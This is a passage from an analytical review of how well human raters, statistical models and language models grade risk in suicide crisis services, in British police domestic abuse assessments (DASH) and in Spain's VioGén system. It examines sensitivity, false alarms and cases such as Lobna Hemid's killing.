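In another 33 conversations, the model raised a flag but the counsellor judged the risk to be lower. The paper gives inconsistent figures for how many of these the reviewers considered higher-risk. The table lists 13, but according to the text, reviewers found lower risk in 40%, which would leave about 20 at higher risk. If the table is right, 30 of the disputed conversations were higher-risk, of which counsellors caught 17 and the model 13. If the text is right, about 37 were higher-risk, of which counsellors caught 17 and the model about 20.

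Counsellors and the model each caught people whom the other missed. This is some of the most direct evidence of its kind from any crisis line, though it comes from only 65 conversations. The reviewers did not reread conversations on which the model and the counsellor agreed, so they could not count the people whom both missed. Some disagreements may also have arisen because one grade reflected the start of the conversation and the other the end. In 20 of the 32 conversations that the model graded lower, the client's problem had been resolved by the end.

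The Sahar researchers gave their model a more difficult task. All 3,309 chats in their main analysis involved some suicide risk, and the model had to pick out the 312 in which a volunteer and a supervisor had called in the police or the online child protection bureau. It caught 49% of these chats, 47% of the chats it flagged were correct, and its AUC was 0.69. The model counted phrases from a list that psychologists had compiled. Talk of a specific plan and an intention to act was the strongest sign of imminent risk, while talk of depressive symptoms was weakly associated with lower imminent risk. Depression may help to distinguish suicidal people from everyone else, but it doesn't identify which suicidal people are about to act.

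Voice recordings could in principle reveal signs of risk that a transcript leaves out. Su, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Acoustic Features for Identifying Suicide Risk in Crisis Hotline Callers*, trained models on the sound of callers' voices at a hotline in north-west China. Their best model identified 76% of the high-risk test clips. But the method relied heavily on raters, who had already listened to the calls and marked the passages in which the caller talked about suicide.

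The researchers also had to discard 361 of their 525 calls, either because the caller's words were unclear or because the counsellor had not properly asked about plans or preparations after the caller disclosed suicidal thoughts. Models of this kind therefore depend on what counsellors ask. If the counsellor never asks about a plan, the recording may contain no evidence of one, and neither the model nor a later reviewer can detect that anything is missing.

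### Language models on helpline transcripts

Large language models, the technology behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can grade a transcript by following written instructions. Researchers can also train them further on a service's own calls. Ma and colleagues further trained models on transcripts from Lebanon's national helpline, comparing those that used the original Arabic with those that used a machine translation into English.

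A call counted as high-risk if the operator had recorded suicidal thoughts with a method, some intent to act or a specific plan. The test set had 60 calls, 18 of them high-risk. The best English model found 16 of the 18 (88.9%) and raised 6 false alarms. The best Arabic model found 12 and raised 3. Before further training, the English model had found 11 and the Arabic model none, so a service should not assume that an off-the-shelf model will work in its callers' language.

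The test included only 18 high-risk calls, so the English model's sensitivity could plausibly be anywhere from 67% to 97%. It was the best of five English models tested on those calls, and the other four detected between 9 and 14 of them. Chance has usually raised the top model's score a little in a small test, so that model will often do worse on new calls.

The sample was also unusual in including only calls of five to ten minutes, which left out the longest conversations. High-risk calls made up 30% of the test set, and 16 of the English model's 22 flags (73%) were correct. If only 3% of calls were high-risk, about 16% of its flags would be correct at the same sensitivity and specificity. As at Crisis Text Line, the labels were the staff's own ratings.

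The German study *Large language model performance versus human expert ratings* compared the language model Mixtral 8x7B with four independent expert raters on 100 transcripts from krisenchat, a crisis text service for young people. Mixtral used a standard list of suicide risk factors to score each transcript and place it in one of four risk levels. Newer models now perform better than Mixtral.

The appendix, *Large Language Models in Automated Suicide Risk Factor Monitoring*, reports that the model's sensitivity was 0.44 for high risk and 0.41 for very high risk with the best-performing instructions. These figures count a transcript as missed if the model assigned it any other risk level. A very-high-risk transcript graded as high therefore counts as a miss, even though a service would probably respond strongly to both. Sensitivity for "high or above" would be more useful.

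The results for individual risk factors are more worrying. The model recognised between 22% and 34% of the suicide plans that the experts had found, depending on its instructions. This matters because plans were the strongest sign of imminent risk in the Sahar chats. With the instructions that worked best overall, the model recognised 86% of cases of hopelessness, but it also reported hopelessness in most of the transcripts where the experts saw none.

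Mixtral's repeated grades of the same transcript were very consistent, more so than the grades given by different experts. A model can make the same error every time, so this consistency does not show that its grades were accurate. *Large language models in adolescent suicide prevention*, a 2026 review, concludes that research on crisis chats has not shown such models to be ready for real-time decisions in services for adolescents.

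### Predicting later suicidal behaviour in Beijing

Researchers at a Beijing hotline labelled calls differently, by whether the caller later showed suicidal behaviour. The hotline's operators ask callers about 12 risk factors, including suicidal plans, severe depression and previous attempts. The answers give a score from 0 to 16, and 8 or more counts as high risk. Operators then follow up with callers and ask whether they have attempted suicide since the call.

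Chen, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Deep Learning and Large Language Models for Audio and Text Analysis*, compared this scale with a language model on 46 callers, 20 of whom later showed suicidal behaviour. Software transcribed each call, and a small language model at the hospital summarised the transcript and removed identifying details. Given examples from six other callers, GPT-4 then scored each summary on the same 16-point range. The researchers also averaged GPT-4's score with the operator's.

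They report percentages, from which it is possible to work out the number of callers behind each result:

| Method | Callers | Later cases caught | False alarms | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operators' scale | 37 | 9 of 15 | 13 of 22 | 60% | 41% |
| GPT-4 with examples | 46 | 18 of 20 | 10 of 26 | 90% | 62% |
| Average of the two | 37 | 13 of 15 | 6 of 22 | 87% | 73% |

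The percentages for the scale and the average match a sample of only 37 callers, while those for GPT-4 alone match all 46. The paper describes all 46 as having complete scale records, so it is unclear why nine are missing. Because the samples differ, the rows are not directly comparable, and the fall in sensitivity from 90% to 87% when the researchers added the scale may not reflect a real difference.

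GPT-4 caught 18 of the 20 cases, so it must have caught at least 13 of the 15 among the 37, even if it caught all five of the others. The average of the two scores caught 13, so adding the operators' scale did not increase the number of cases found. It may have reduced false alarms, because GPT-4 alone must have raised between 6 and 10 among the 22 non-cases, compared with 6 for the average.

The operators flagged nine of the 15 people who later showed suicidal behaviour (60%) and 59% of those who did not, which is no better than flagging callers at random. But 15 people is a very small sample, and the operators had acted on their own grades by making safety plans with callers at imminent risk, contacting families or calling the police. If those actions prevented some attempts, the figures understate how well the operators graded risk.

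GPT-4 also had more information than operators did when they scored callers. An operator usually completes the scale in 10 to 15 minutes, but GPT-4 read transcripts of whole calls, which averaged about an hour across the hotline's recordings. The transcripts included the callers' answers that operators had scored, along with everything said afterwards. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their system is too slow to help an operator during a call.

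The operators did better in a larger test by the same group. In *An Exploratory Deep Learning Approach for Predicting Subsequent Suicidal Acts*, Song, Zhao and colleagues (2024) tested a model that analysed recordings of the first 30 minutes of each call. The test used 310 callers, half of whom showed suicidal behaviour within 12 months. The operators' scale correctly flagged 121 of these 155 callers (78%), and the model flagged 132 (85%). The scale wrongly flagged 76 of the other callers, and the model 84.

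Much of the model's advantage could therefore have come from flagging more people. Only 8.4% of the hotline's 8,838 followed-up callers later showed suicidal behaviour, compared with half of the test sample. At that rate, the model would correctly flag about six more people per 1,000 callers than the scale and raise about 47 more false alarms. Roughly 13% of the flags from either method would be correct. If GPT-4 performed as it did in the smaller study, about 18% of its flags would be correct, and it would flag more than four callers in ten.

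Ma and colleagues cite a later study, from 2025, that instead analysed the emotion in Chinese hotline callers' voices. Its team overlaps with the Beijing group.

Chen and colleagues describe two callers who scored as low to moderate risk on the operator's scale but later showed suicidal behaviour. One was a 24-year-old man who had lost his job and spoke of specific plans. He scored 6 on the scale and GPT-4 gave him 10, so the average of 8 was just enough to flag him. If GPT-4 had given him 9, still a high-risk score, the average would have been too low to flag him.

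The other was a 13-year-old girl who talked about feeling helpless and not understanding why her parents had had children. The summary recorded suicidal thoughts but no plan, and both the scale and GPT-4 gave her a score of 6. She later attempted suicide. Averaging the two scores, or acting when either one raised a flag, would still have missed her. The researchers concluded that adolescents need separate criteria.

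### Crisis alerts in a consumer chatbot

Many people now describe their symptoms to a chatbot without contacting a crisis line. An independent test of ChatGPT Health, OpenAI's consumer health service, published in Nature Medicine in February 2026, found that its crisis alerts appeared inconsistently. A missed alert may be harder to correct than ranking a texter too low in a crisis line's queue, because that texter will still reach a counsellor who can ask about suicide.

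## How police officers and advocates grade domestic abuse victims

Police forces can check their grades against later events more easily than crisis lines can, because they know who the victim is and record any further reported attack on her in the same database as the original grade. British researchers have used these records to test officers' grades of tens of thousands of victims, and most have found the grades little better than chance at predicting further attacks.

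### The DASH checklist and the conference it leads to

Most British police forces have used the DASH (Domestic Abuse, Stalking and Harassment and Honour-Based Violence) questionnaire since 2009. An officer who attends a domestic abuse call asks the victim 27 questions, such as whether she is very frightened, whether the abuse is getting worse and whether the abuser has ever tried to strangle her. The officer records each answer as "yes", "no" or "not known", then grades the case as standard, medium or high risk.

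*Dashing Hopes?* (Turner, Medina and Brown, 2019) defines the grades. A high grade means the officer believes serious harm could happen at any time. A medium grade means serious harm is unlikely unless the victim's or abuser's circumstances change, and a standard grade means there is no evidence that serious harm is likely. High-grade cases normally go to a multi-agency risk assessment conference (MARAC) for a joint protection plan. Victims with a medium grade get much less help.

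A case can reach the conference by three routes. The first is the number of "yes" answers, with a suggested threshold of 14. The second is professional judgement, for instance when a worker thinks the victim is playing down the abuse. The third is repeated or escalating abuse.

The judgement route is meant to catch victims whom the count misses. SafeLives describes it as a safeguard but gives no figures for how many victims enter by it or what happens to them. Officers do seem to use it. In Greater Manchester, they graded 9% of cases as high risk even though the average form had only 4.9 "yes" answers (Grogger, Gupta and colleagues, 2020, *Comparing Conventional and Machine-Learning Approaches to Risk Assessment in Domestic Abuse Cases*).

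In *The Domestic Abuse, Stalking and Harassment and Honour-Based Violence (DASH) Risk Assessment*, Caulfield, Gray and colleagues (2025) compared officers' risk grades with a simple count of "yes" answers on the DASH, using records from Dyfed-Powys Police in Wales. The two predicted later violence almost equally well. Officers may have identified some at-risk victims whom the count would have missed, but if so, they probably lost about as much accuracy on other cases.

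Forces also apply the same checklist very differently. Grogger and colleagues cite a 2014 police inspectorate report in which ten of the 28 forces with data graded fewer than 10% of domestic abuse cases as high risk, and three graded more than 80% that way. Differences between local victims can hardly explain a gap that wide. A force that grades four in five victims as high risk will miss few people in danger, but a conference can't use those grades to decide whom to discuss first.

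Some of the variation may come from who sets the grade. In some forces the officer who attends the call sets it, in others a specialist sets it later from the completed form, and in others a second assessor reviews every grade.

### Officers' grades and later attacks

Turner, Medina and Brown used records from a large city police force that they agreed not to name. The force responded to about 350,000 domestic abuse incidents between 2011 and 2016. They kept one incident for each abuser and victim, and dropped forms on which every answer was "not known". This left 41,570 incidents between partners or former partners.

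A victim counted as seriously harmed again if, within a year, someone was charged with a violent or sexual offence against her at least as severe as assault with injury. This happened to 5.6% of the victims. The table shows how officers had graded them at the first incident.

| Officer's grade | Victims seriously harmed again | All other victims |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 67.2% | 76.7% |
| Medium | 27.0% | 19.7% |
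| High | 5.7% | 3.5% |

Officers' grades predicted further serious harm only slightly better than guessing, with an AUC of 0.544 (0.5 is chance). Among 1,000 victims, 56 suffered serious harm again, and officers had graded about three of those 56 as high risk.

Protection may have prevented some attacks on victims graded high risk, which would make officers' grades look less accurate than they were. But officers graded only 37 of every 1,000 victims as high risk, too few for this effect to explain most of the missed cases. If protection halved the attacks on this group, the officers' true sensitivity was about 11% instead of 5.7%. Even if all 37 would have been attacked without protection, their sensitivity was only 41%.

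It is also unclear how much protection victims gain from being graded high-risk. *Criminal Charges, Risk Assessment, and Violent Recidivism in Cases of Domestic Abuse* (Black, Grogger and colleagues, 2023) compared the effect of charging the abuser with the effect of the protective services that follow a high grade. Grogger summarised the results in a 2024 talk on this group's research in Greater Manchester, *An Assessment of Risk Assessment in Cases of Domestic Abuse*. Charging the abuser lowered the chance of serious repeat violence by about 5 percentage points, or roughly 40% of the usual rate. The estimate for protective services was a reduction of 0.7 points, which Grogger treats as no effect.

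For these estimates, the researchers weighted the cases so that victims who received a response resembled those who did not on everything in the records, including their DASH answers. They had to assume that, among similar cases, officers' choices were as good as random. Grogger calls this a strong assumption. If officers gave high grades to victims because of danger that was visible at the scene but not in the records, those victims started out at greater risk than the victims they were compared with, and the estimate understates how much the services helped them.

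### Models built on the answers and on police records

Turner and colleagues tested in 2019 whether officers were combining useful answers badly or the answers were of little use to anyone. They fitted eight kinds of statistical model to the 27 answers. Logistic regression, a fairly simple method that gives each answer a weight, did about as well as any of the others, with an AUC of 0.596.

They then set the model's threshold, aiming to flag as many victims as the officers did. On cases not used to build it, the model caught 10.8% of the victims who were seriously harmed again, compared with 8.6% for the officers. (The officers' figure is 5.7% in the main results, and the paper does not explain the difference.) In a year with 30,000 victims, the model would have identified about 40 more of those who were seriously harmed again than the officers did, but it would still have missed about nine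 in ten.

Grogger and colleagues compared the answers with police records, using about 165,000 calls to Greater Manchester Police about heterosexual partners or former partners. They wanted to predict whether the same two people would have another reported incident within a year that involved a sexual offence or violence with injury. Such an incident followed 11.8% of calls.

The researchers' main model was a random forest, which builds many decision trees on different random samples of the data and combines their predictions. One version used the DASH answers and the officer's grade. Another used the previous two years of police records on the couple, such as the number of domestic abuse calls and violent offences. A third used both. The researchers set each model to accept about ten false alarms to avoid one missed case, and tested it on roughly 16,200 calls not used to train it. The number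 of missed cases comes from the paper, and the other figures are calculated from the paper's error rates.

| Method | Calls flagged | Cases caught | Cases missed | Flags that were correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Officers' high grades | 8.5% | 215 | 1,702 | 16% |
| Model with DASH answers | about 50% | 1,283 | 634 | 16% |
| Model with police records | about 45% | 1,330 | 587 | 18% |
| Model with both | about 43% | 1,356 | 561 | 19% |

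The model with DASH answers missed about 1,070 fewer cases than the officers did. Grogger and colleagues calculate that this would mean 2,465 fewer missed cases a year across the whole force. But the model achieved this by flagging half of all calls, nearly six times as many as the officers did, which would give conferences more victims than they could discuss.

When the researchers made the models flag about as many calls as the officers did, the models lost most of their advantage. Of the calls that officers had not graded as high risk, 11.5% were followed by another violent incident, compared with about 11% of the calls that the DASH-based models left unflagged. That is roughly 70 fewer missed cases out of more than 1,900. The models that used police records did somewhat better. Adding the DASH answers to the records made little difference at either threshold.

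A larger set of records improved prediction much more. Turner, Brown and Medina-Ariza (2022), in *Predicting Domestic Abuse (Fairly) and Police Risk Assessment*, again used a large city force's 350,000 incidents. They gave their model the DASH answers, up to ten years of criminal history for both people, the couple's earlier domestic abuse incidents, their ages and some facts about the neighbourhood. For violence between partners, the AUC was 0.748. Removing everything that came from DASH lowered it by 0.0001. The strongest predictor was how recently the abuser had been involved in another domestic abuse incident.

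This time the model did better than the officers even when both flagged about 4.2% of victims. It identified 19.1% of the victims whose partners seriously harmed them again, compared with 3.7% for the officers. The model's predictions were more accurate than the officers' for victims in every ethnic group and at every level of neighbourhood deprivation, although its accuracy varied between groups.

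The results also show whether officers caught people whom the model missed. Of the victims whom the model correctly flagged, officers had graded 40.9% as standard risk and 43.7% as medium, which leaves about 15% whom they had graded as high. Applied to 1,000 victims who were seriously harmed again, these percentages give the following overlap:

| | Officers graded high | Officers graded lower |
|---|---|---|
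| Model flagged | 29 | 162 |
| Model did not flag | 8 | 801 |

Officers therefore identified very few victims the model missed. In a year with 30,000 victims, a force that used the model and also acted on every high grade from officers would identify about nine more people than with the model alone, but could have to handle up to about 1,200 extra flags. Both methods missed about 80% of the victims. The table may understate what officers contributed, because it omits any victim they successfully protected.

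### Deadly violence in Dyfed-Powys

Caulfield and colleagues, who looked at more serious harm, obtained the best results for DASH. From almost 25,000 incidents between 2016 and 2019, they identified 141 people who had committed murder, manslaughter, attempted murder, arson endangering life or assault with intent to cause serious harm. Only 62 had an earlier DASH assessment that the researchers could use, so officers could not have flagged the other 79 from a DASH form, however well they graded the forms.

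Officers had given a high grade in 16 of the 62 cases (26%), compared with 23 of 432 in a control group (5%). The AUC was 0.67 (plausible range 0.59 to 0.75), similar to those of the best-known domestic violence checklists in other countries.

The force's training and checks may explain its better result. It had trained its front-line staff in how to complete the form and in coercive control, where an abuser dominates a partner through threats, isolation and surveillance. During each call, staff at a special desk searched police records and told the officer what they found, and a supervisor reviewed every grade. However, the researchers, two of whom worked for the force, did not compare it with any other.

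The choice of control group also made the task easier. The controls had only one domestic abuse offence in the whole period, so the study compared the most dangerous offenders with the least persistent. In practice, an officer must also distinguish dangerous offenders from the many who offend repeatedly without trying to kill anyone. Officers had graded 16% of persistent offenders as high risk, three times the rate among the controls.

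Even when the comparison group is one-time offenders, most high-risk grades would be false alarms. The force had 9,201 people who fitted the definition of a control. If officers graded 5.3% of them as high risk, there would be about 490 false alarms alongside the 16 high-risk grades that preceded deadly violence, so about 3% of high-risk grades would be correct.

The researchers found that 15 of the 27 questions did not clearly separate the deadly group from the controls. They built a short version from five that did: the abuser's criminal record, problems with drugs, alcohol or mental health, breaches of bail or court orders, use of weapons, and recent separation. The short version had an AUC of 0.80, compared with 0.82 for a score based only on the number of offences and violent offences in police records.

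Both figures are probably too high. Caulfield and colleagues tested the five questions on the same cases they had used to choose them, and they warn that the short version needs a trial on new cases. The criminal record score has another problem, because the researchers selected the controls partly for having few offences.

Caulfield and colleagues also object to judging a checklist only by the deaths it failed to predict. They cite Chalkley and Strang, who studied murders and near-murders in Dorset and found that 45 of 67 cases with an earlier assessment had not received a high grade. A fairly good method can produce this result if it gives nearly everyone a lower grade. Suppose officers grade 50 of 1,000 victims as high risk, and 10% of these suffer a near-fatal attack, compared with 1% of the other 950. The victims graded high risk are ten times as likely to be attacked, yet 9 or 10 of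 the 14 or 15 attacks happen to victims with lower grades.

### How officers reach their grades

Part of the problem is the information officers collect. Question 27 asks whether the abuser has ever been in trouble with the police, which the force can check. Turner, Medina and Brown found that when officers recorded "no", police records contradicted the answer 52% of the time, and when they recorded "not known", the abuser had a criminal history in 76% of cases. Officers were supposed to check but evidently often did not.

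The other questions have no such check, and the victim may be injured, frightened or distrustful of the police when officers ask them. Reviews of domestic homicides have repeatedly found poor information-gathering.

Officers also gave the most weight to victims' answers about their fear and whether they believed the abuse was getting worse, but these answers did little to predict which victims would suffer another recorded attack. The abuser's criminal record and his problems with drugs, alcohol or mental health were better predictors, though still weak ones. Some "yes" answers were even associated with lower risk. For example, victims who reported conflict over contact with children were less likely to be seriously harmed again, perhaps because other agencies were already involved with the family.

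In a 2024 talk, Grogger described how he and his colleagues tried to measure these mistakes after allowing for protection. They used a causal forest, a version of the random forest that estimates how much an intervention changes the outcome for each kind of case. The methods for bail decisions would not work here because police forces don't assign officers to calls at random. If the causal forest estimates that protection lowered the risk to 100 high-graded victims by 10 percentage points, then about ten of the apparent false alarms in the records were correct predictions. The researchers used these estimates to work out who would have been attacked without protection, then compared the results with officers' grades.

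Correcting for the effect of protection raised the number of correct high grades and lowered the number of false alarms, as expected, but officers' predictions remained poor. The correction was unlikely to change much because the same researchers had estimated that protection had almost no effect. Both the estimate and the correction assume that the records contain everything that influenced the officers.

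The researchers then compared each DASH answer's effect on officers' grades with its effect on the corrected outcome. One of the two main errors of judgement they found was that officers overreacted to vivid details. A threat to kill raised the chance of a high grade by 11.5 percentage points more than it raised the chance of serious repeat violence. For an injury at the current incident, the difference was 8.4 points.

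Officers also gave too much weight to features that are rare but typical of dangerous cases, such as strangulation or the use of a weapon. Psychologists call this error representativeness bias. Officers gave no weight to the abuser's alcohol or drug problems, although these predicted further violence. Such problems are present in nearly 40% of incidents, so officers who ignore them overlook many victims.

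The later paper from this project, *Explaining the Predictive Performance of Police in Cases of Domestic Abuse*, also reports signs that officers sort cases into broad categories and consider only some of the information. Its most useful finding for a service is that using information from outside the questionnaire improved the predictions of more skilled officers but worsened those of less skilled officers.

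This may explain why officers' judgement seems to add so little on average. If some officers notice a real danger that the form leaves out and others act on a misleading impression, their effects can cancel out in a force's overall figures. In a preliminary analysis, Turner and colleagues found that officers who were better at grading also recorded more informative answers, so they may also be better at talking to victims.

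Officers have little chance to get better at grading risk, because forces seldom tell them what happened to the victims. Many also handle few cases, and even the busiest officer in the Greater Manchester data had attended only 282 domestic abuse calls.

### What police records leave out

Most of these studies count repeat assaults, but the public and ministers worry most about killings, which are far harder to predict. The BBC's *Domestic abuse screening tool doesn't work, minister says* reports 108 domestic homicides in England and Wales in the year to March 2024, and cites police chiefs' estimate of more than 400,000 recorded domestic abuse incidents a year. That is about one killing for every 3,700 incidents. A method with 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity, far better than any in this field, would flag about 400 incidents for each one that preceded a killing. A model that predicts assaults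 well may also predict homicide poorly, if the couples who call the police most often are not the ones in which the abuser is most likely to kill.

Recorded assaults also leave out coercive control. Suppose an officer grades a woman as high risk because her partner controls her money, follows her and has cut her off from her family. If he doesn't assault her in the next year, or she doesn't report it, the researchers count the grade as a false alarm. This probably explains some of the officers' apparent mistakes. In Dyfed-Powys, 48% of victims in the deadly group had described the abuser as controlling or excessively jealous, compared with 35% of controls. The studies of repeat assault, however, gave little weight to such answers. Turner, Medina and Brown themselves warn that relying on recorded physical harm could lead the police to neglect less visible harm.

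Under-reporting can make a model look more accurate than an officer. Caulfield and colleagues cite estimates that only 20% to 24% of domestic violence incidents reach the police. Suppose two women face the same danger, but one always calls the police and the other will never call again. A model that relies on the number of previous calls will give the first woman a higher score. If both are attacked, police records will show only the attack on the first, and the model will appear to have ranked them correctly. An officer who graded both as high risk will appear to have raised a false alarm about the second.

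It is hard to say how much of the models' advantage comes from this. Victims are more likely to report severe attacks, which should limit the effect when researchers count only serious harm. But the effect is strongest for the models with the best results, because they depend most on police records.

None of these studies tested advocates' grades. An advocate may talk to the victim several times, away from the abuser and without the pressure of an emergency call, so the victim's answers could be more complete. Advocates also use the form to plan for her safety, and the answer to a question that predicts nothing may still show what help she needs. Many charities' contracts with public bodies require them to use DASH. The manager of Sistah Space, which supports women of African and Caribbean heritage, told the BBC that some of its clients score low even though its specialists can tell that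 their situation is serious. The judgement route is meant for such cases, but these accounts don't show how often the specialists are right.

### DARA and the debate over replacing DASH

After the inspectorate's critical report in 2014, the College of Policing, the professional body for police in England and Wales, reviewed DASH. It was concerned that officers using the form were not collecting consistent information about risk. It developed and piloted a replacement, the Domestic Abuse Risk Assessment (DARA), with the aim of asking fewer, clearer questions.

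The National Police Chiefs' Council decided in 2022 that forces should switch to DARA, but the change has been slow. When the BBC sent freedom of information requests to forces across the UK, 20 of the 39 that replied were still using DASH.

DARA is only for the police, and SafeLives points out that it doesn't cover some forms of abuse, including honour-based abuse. So advocates, social workers and health staff who need a shared checklist still depend on DASH. An officer and an advocate can now ask the same victim different questions, which makes their grades harder to compare.

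Better questions could make officers' grades more accurate, since much of the problem with DASH is in the answers. But the largest improvement in the studies came from using police records, which a force can do with either DASH or DARA. DASH answers added almost nothing to those records, but this may not be true of DARA, whose questions are different.

In August 2025 Jess Phillips, then the minister responsible for safeguarding, told the BBC that DASH "doesn't work". She said services would have to make the best of it until she could replace it with something that worked. She also argued that what agencies do after the assessment matters much more than the score. Evidence from Greater Manchester gives that argument some support, because charging abusers appeared to reduce violence there, while the services that followed a high grade did not appear to. Meanwhile, families were exploring legal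 action over the deaths of women whom abusers had killed after officers graded them below high risk.

SafeLives, which still promotes DASH, agreed that the form needed updating but asked the government not to withdraw it without a tested alternative. It called for a government-led review of the whole response to risk, including training and the capacity of the conferences. The Home Office commissioned the charity to hold workshops with survivors, front-line workers and agencies and report what they said. SafeLives stressed that this work was not a review or rewrite of DASH.

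In his talk, Grogger favours replacing officers' judgement with a model over abandoning risk assessment or training officers better. He would keep risk assessment because it can bring help to victims even when nobody is prosecuted. He doubts that better training would be enough because algorithms outperform almost two-thirds of radiologists at reading chest X-rays, even though radiologists train for years. London police recruits, he notes, get 16 weeks of classroom training to cover every aspect of their job.

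The later finding about skilled officers weakens the case for replacing officers' judgement altogether, because a force that did so would lose what its best officers notice. To make use of their judgement, a force would first have to identify them by comparing each officer's grades with what later happened to the victims.

Grogger and colleagues had earlier proposed screening calls in two stages. First, a model would search the records of the two people involved and give low priority to cases where it predicted no further violence. Call handlers would then have more time to question the remaining callers and work out which were in real danger. The second stage needs a questionnaire that can separate true cases from false alarms among people the model has flagged. When the researchers used the DASH answers for this, the second stage flagged hardly anyone.

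## Spain's VioGén score, which officers may raise but seldom do

In Spain's VioGén system, a computer sets the risk grade and the officer then decides whether to raise it, whereas British officers who use DASH set the grade themselves. VioGén is for women abused by a male partner or former partner, and police have used it since 2007 everywhere in Spain except Catalonia and the Basque Country. By January 2025 it had covered more than 831,500 women, according to the Secretaría de Estado de Seguridad's *Instrucción 1/2025* (2025), the Interior Ministry document that sets out the current rules.

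### From the interview to protection

An officer interviews the woman and fills in a form with 35 questions about the violence, the abuser, the woman and any children. The questions cover whether threats or attacks have escalated in the past six months, whether the abuser has an addiction, and whether the woman has said she wants to leave him, among other things. The rules require officers to check her account against witnesses, relatives and documents, and to finish a first assessment before she leaves the station. They can redo it for up to 72 hours as they learn more.

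The computer then adds up the answers:

score = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ

Here x is 1 if a warning sign is present and 0 if it isn't, and w is the sign's weight. *The External Audit of the VioGén System* (2022), by Eticas, a Spanish organisation that audits algorithms, gives the cut-offs for an earlier version of the form. A total of up to about 9.4 meant negligible risk, up to 21.9 low, up to 34.7 medium, up to 45.3 high, and anything above that extreme. A mental disorder in the abuser added 3 points. A woman with 20 points from other answers would therefore get a low-risk grade if the officer didn't know about the disorder, and a medium-risk grade if the officer did.

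The current system, VioGén-2, came into use in October 2024, according to the Ministry of Territorial Policy and Democratic Memory's *The new protocol adapts the operating procedure to the dynamics* (2025). It does not learn from new cases, and its cut-offs do not change with use. Rules in force from mid-2025 abolished the negligible risk level, partly because some women at that level had later suffered attacks that could be serious. At each of the four remaining levels, police must take certain measures in addition to those required at the levels below.

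| Level | Main police measures | Next routine reassessment |
|---|---|---|
| Low | Emergency numbers, safety advice, contact by phone or in person | Within 60 days if a court order is in force, otherwise 90 |
| Medium | Occasional patrols near her home and work, escorts where needed, a move to a refuge where appropriate | Within 30 days |
| High | Frequent checks on the abuser's movements, a request for an electronic tag | Within 7 days |
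| Extreme | Round-the-clock protection, intensive monitoring of the abuser | Within 72 hours |

Officers do these reassessments with a second form, which tracks how the risk changes. If the woman makes a new complaint or the abuser breaches a court order, they go back to the first form. The time between assessments can matter. The BBC's *Police algorithm said Lina was at 'medium' risk. Then she was killed* describes a woman in Benalmádena whom police had graded medium risk. She died in a fire at her home three weeks later, in February 2025, before her 30-day follow-up was due. Police arrested her former partner.

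At each assessment, officers may raise the grade if they have noticed signs of danger that the form doesn't cover, but they may not lower it, even if they think it overstates the risk.

Since 2019 VioGén has also run a second calculation, the H scale, to detect a risk of very serious or lethal violence. It uses some of the same answers, so the officer doesn't fill in another form. It is needed because the main score estimates the risk of any new abuse, however minor, including psychological abuse and breaches of court orders, as Martinez, Garcia and colleagues explain. When the H scale raises an alert, VioGén produces a notice for the judge and prosecutor that recommends further assessment. Police must then usually wait at least seven days before the first reassessment, so that the grade doesn't fall while the woman is still in great danger.

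### How the developers tested the scores

To build and test an earlier version of the main score, its developers followed 3,907 women who had reported abuse between late September and 1 December 2015. They counted new incidents until the end of April 2016, which gave each woman five to seven months of follow-up. They used 60% of the cases to set the weights and the other 40% to check them. Weighting the answers instead of counting them raised the AUC by only about 2 percentage points.

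The developers chose the cut-offs to leave few missed cases at the lowest level, place most of the serious cases at medium or above, and produce a spread of grades that the police had the resources to handle. The cut-offs therefore depend on police capacity as well as danger.

Eticas quotes the developers' results for the H scale but gives no sensitivity or AUC for the main score. The developers reported that the H scale had an AUC of 0.80, a sensitivity of 84%, a specificity of 60% and a positive predictive value of 19%. The last figure implies that about one in ten of the cases they tested were true cases. Killings are far rarer in practice, at about 0.03% of reported victims, according to a ministry figure in a 2024 New York Times investigation reprinted by The Star. At that rate, and with the same sensitivity and specificity, only about one alert in 1,600 would concern a woman who was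 later killed.

According to Eticas, ministry staff or people with ties to the police carried out most of the published research on VioGén. The ministry credits the system with a fall in repeat attacks, from 40% of cases to about 15% since 2007. Some of that fall may well be due to VioGén, which brought regular follow-up and compulsory protection as well as a score. But a comparison over time can't separate the effect of the score from the effect of protection, or from changes in which women go to the police.

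### Lobna Hemid

In January 2022 Lobna Hemid, who lived outside Madrid, told police that her husband had beaten her with a piece of a broken shoe rack and that he regularly punched and kicked her. VioGén graded her low risk. The officers accepted the grade and she went home without further protection. Her husband spent the night in custody and was released the next day. Seven weeks later he stabbed her to death and killed himself.

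The Times investigation found several ways the police could have learned more. Hemid was tired during the interview and wanted to go home. Her neighbours, who had heard her screams, told the newspaper that no one had interviewed them. Staff at her children's school had seen signs of trouble, but no one interviewed them either. Her family said that her husband had a life-threatening cancer that made him behave erratically.

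After the assessment, Hemid won a restraining order within days, but according to family and friends her husband moved to a flat less than 500 metres away and kept threatening her. When her brother-in-law asked her public lawyer for help, he was told that the police would do nothing because her score was low, even though the reported threats were new evidence that the score was wrong.

The police have not released the completed form, so outsiders cannot tell whether better answers would have raised the score. Hemid had already told officers about years of violence and an attack with a weapon. Better interviews would solve the problem if the form lacked important facts, but not if it contained them and the scoring gave them too little weight.

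In another case, a woman called Luz told the Times that she had been too frightened and ashamed to give police the full story, and repeatedly got a low grade. After she worked with a lawyer who specialised in gender violence, her grade rose to extreme and she received round-the-clock protection.

### Why officers keep 95% of the grades

Officers keep the computed grade in about 95% of cases. Eticas takes this figure from a 2014 doctoral thesis by Jorge Zurita Bayona. The ministry's book on the forms, *La valoración policial del riesgo de violencia contra la mujer pareja*, by González Álvarez, López Ossorio and Muñoz Rivas, lists him as a collaborator. Officials gave the Times about the same figure in 2024. The thesis predates the H scale, VioGén-2 and the current form.

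Raising even 5% of grades could make a noticeable difference, because only about 13% of active cases were at medium or above in 2021. If officers raised 5 grades in every 100, all from low to medium, those cases could make up more than a third of the cases at medium or above. But no one outside the ministry knows which grades officers raise.

One explanation for the 95% is that officers defer to the computer even when they have doubts, a form of automation bias. Susana Pavlou, who co-wrote a European Union report on VioGén, told the Times that the algorithm partly "absolves the police of any responsibility" for assessing the situation. The rules may encourage deference, since officers see the grade before they decide whether to raise it.

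Officers may also simply agree with the grade. They supply all the answers, so an officer who thinks a woman is in danger may mark a doubtful warning sign as present, and her score will then already reflect his judgement. The statistics also count some disagreement as acceptance, because an officer who thinks a grade is too high can't lower it.

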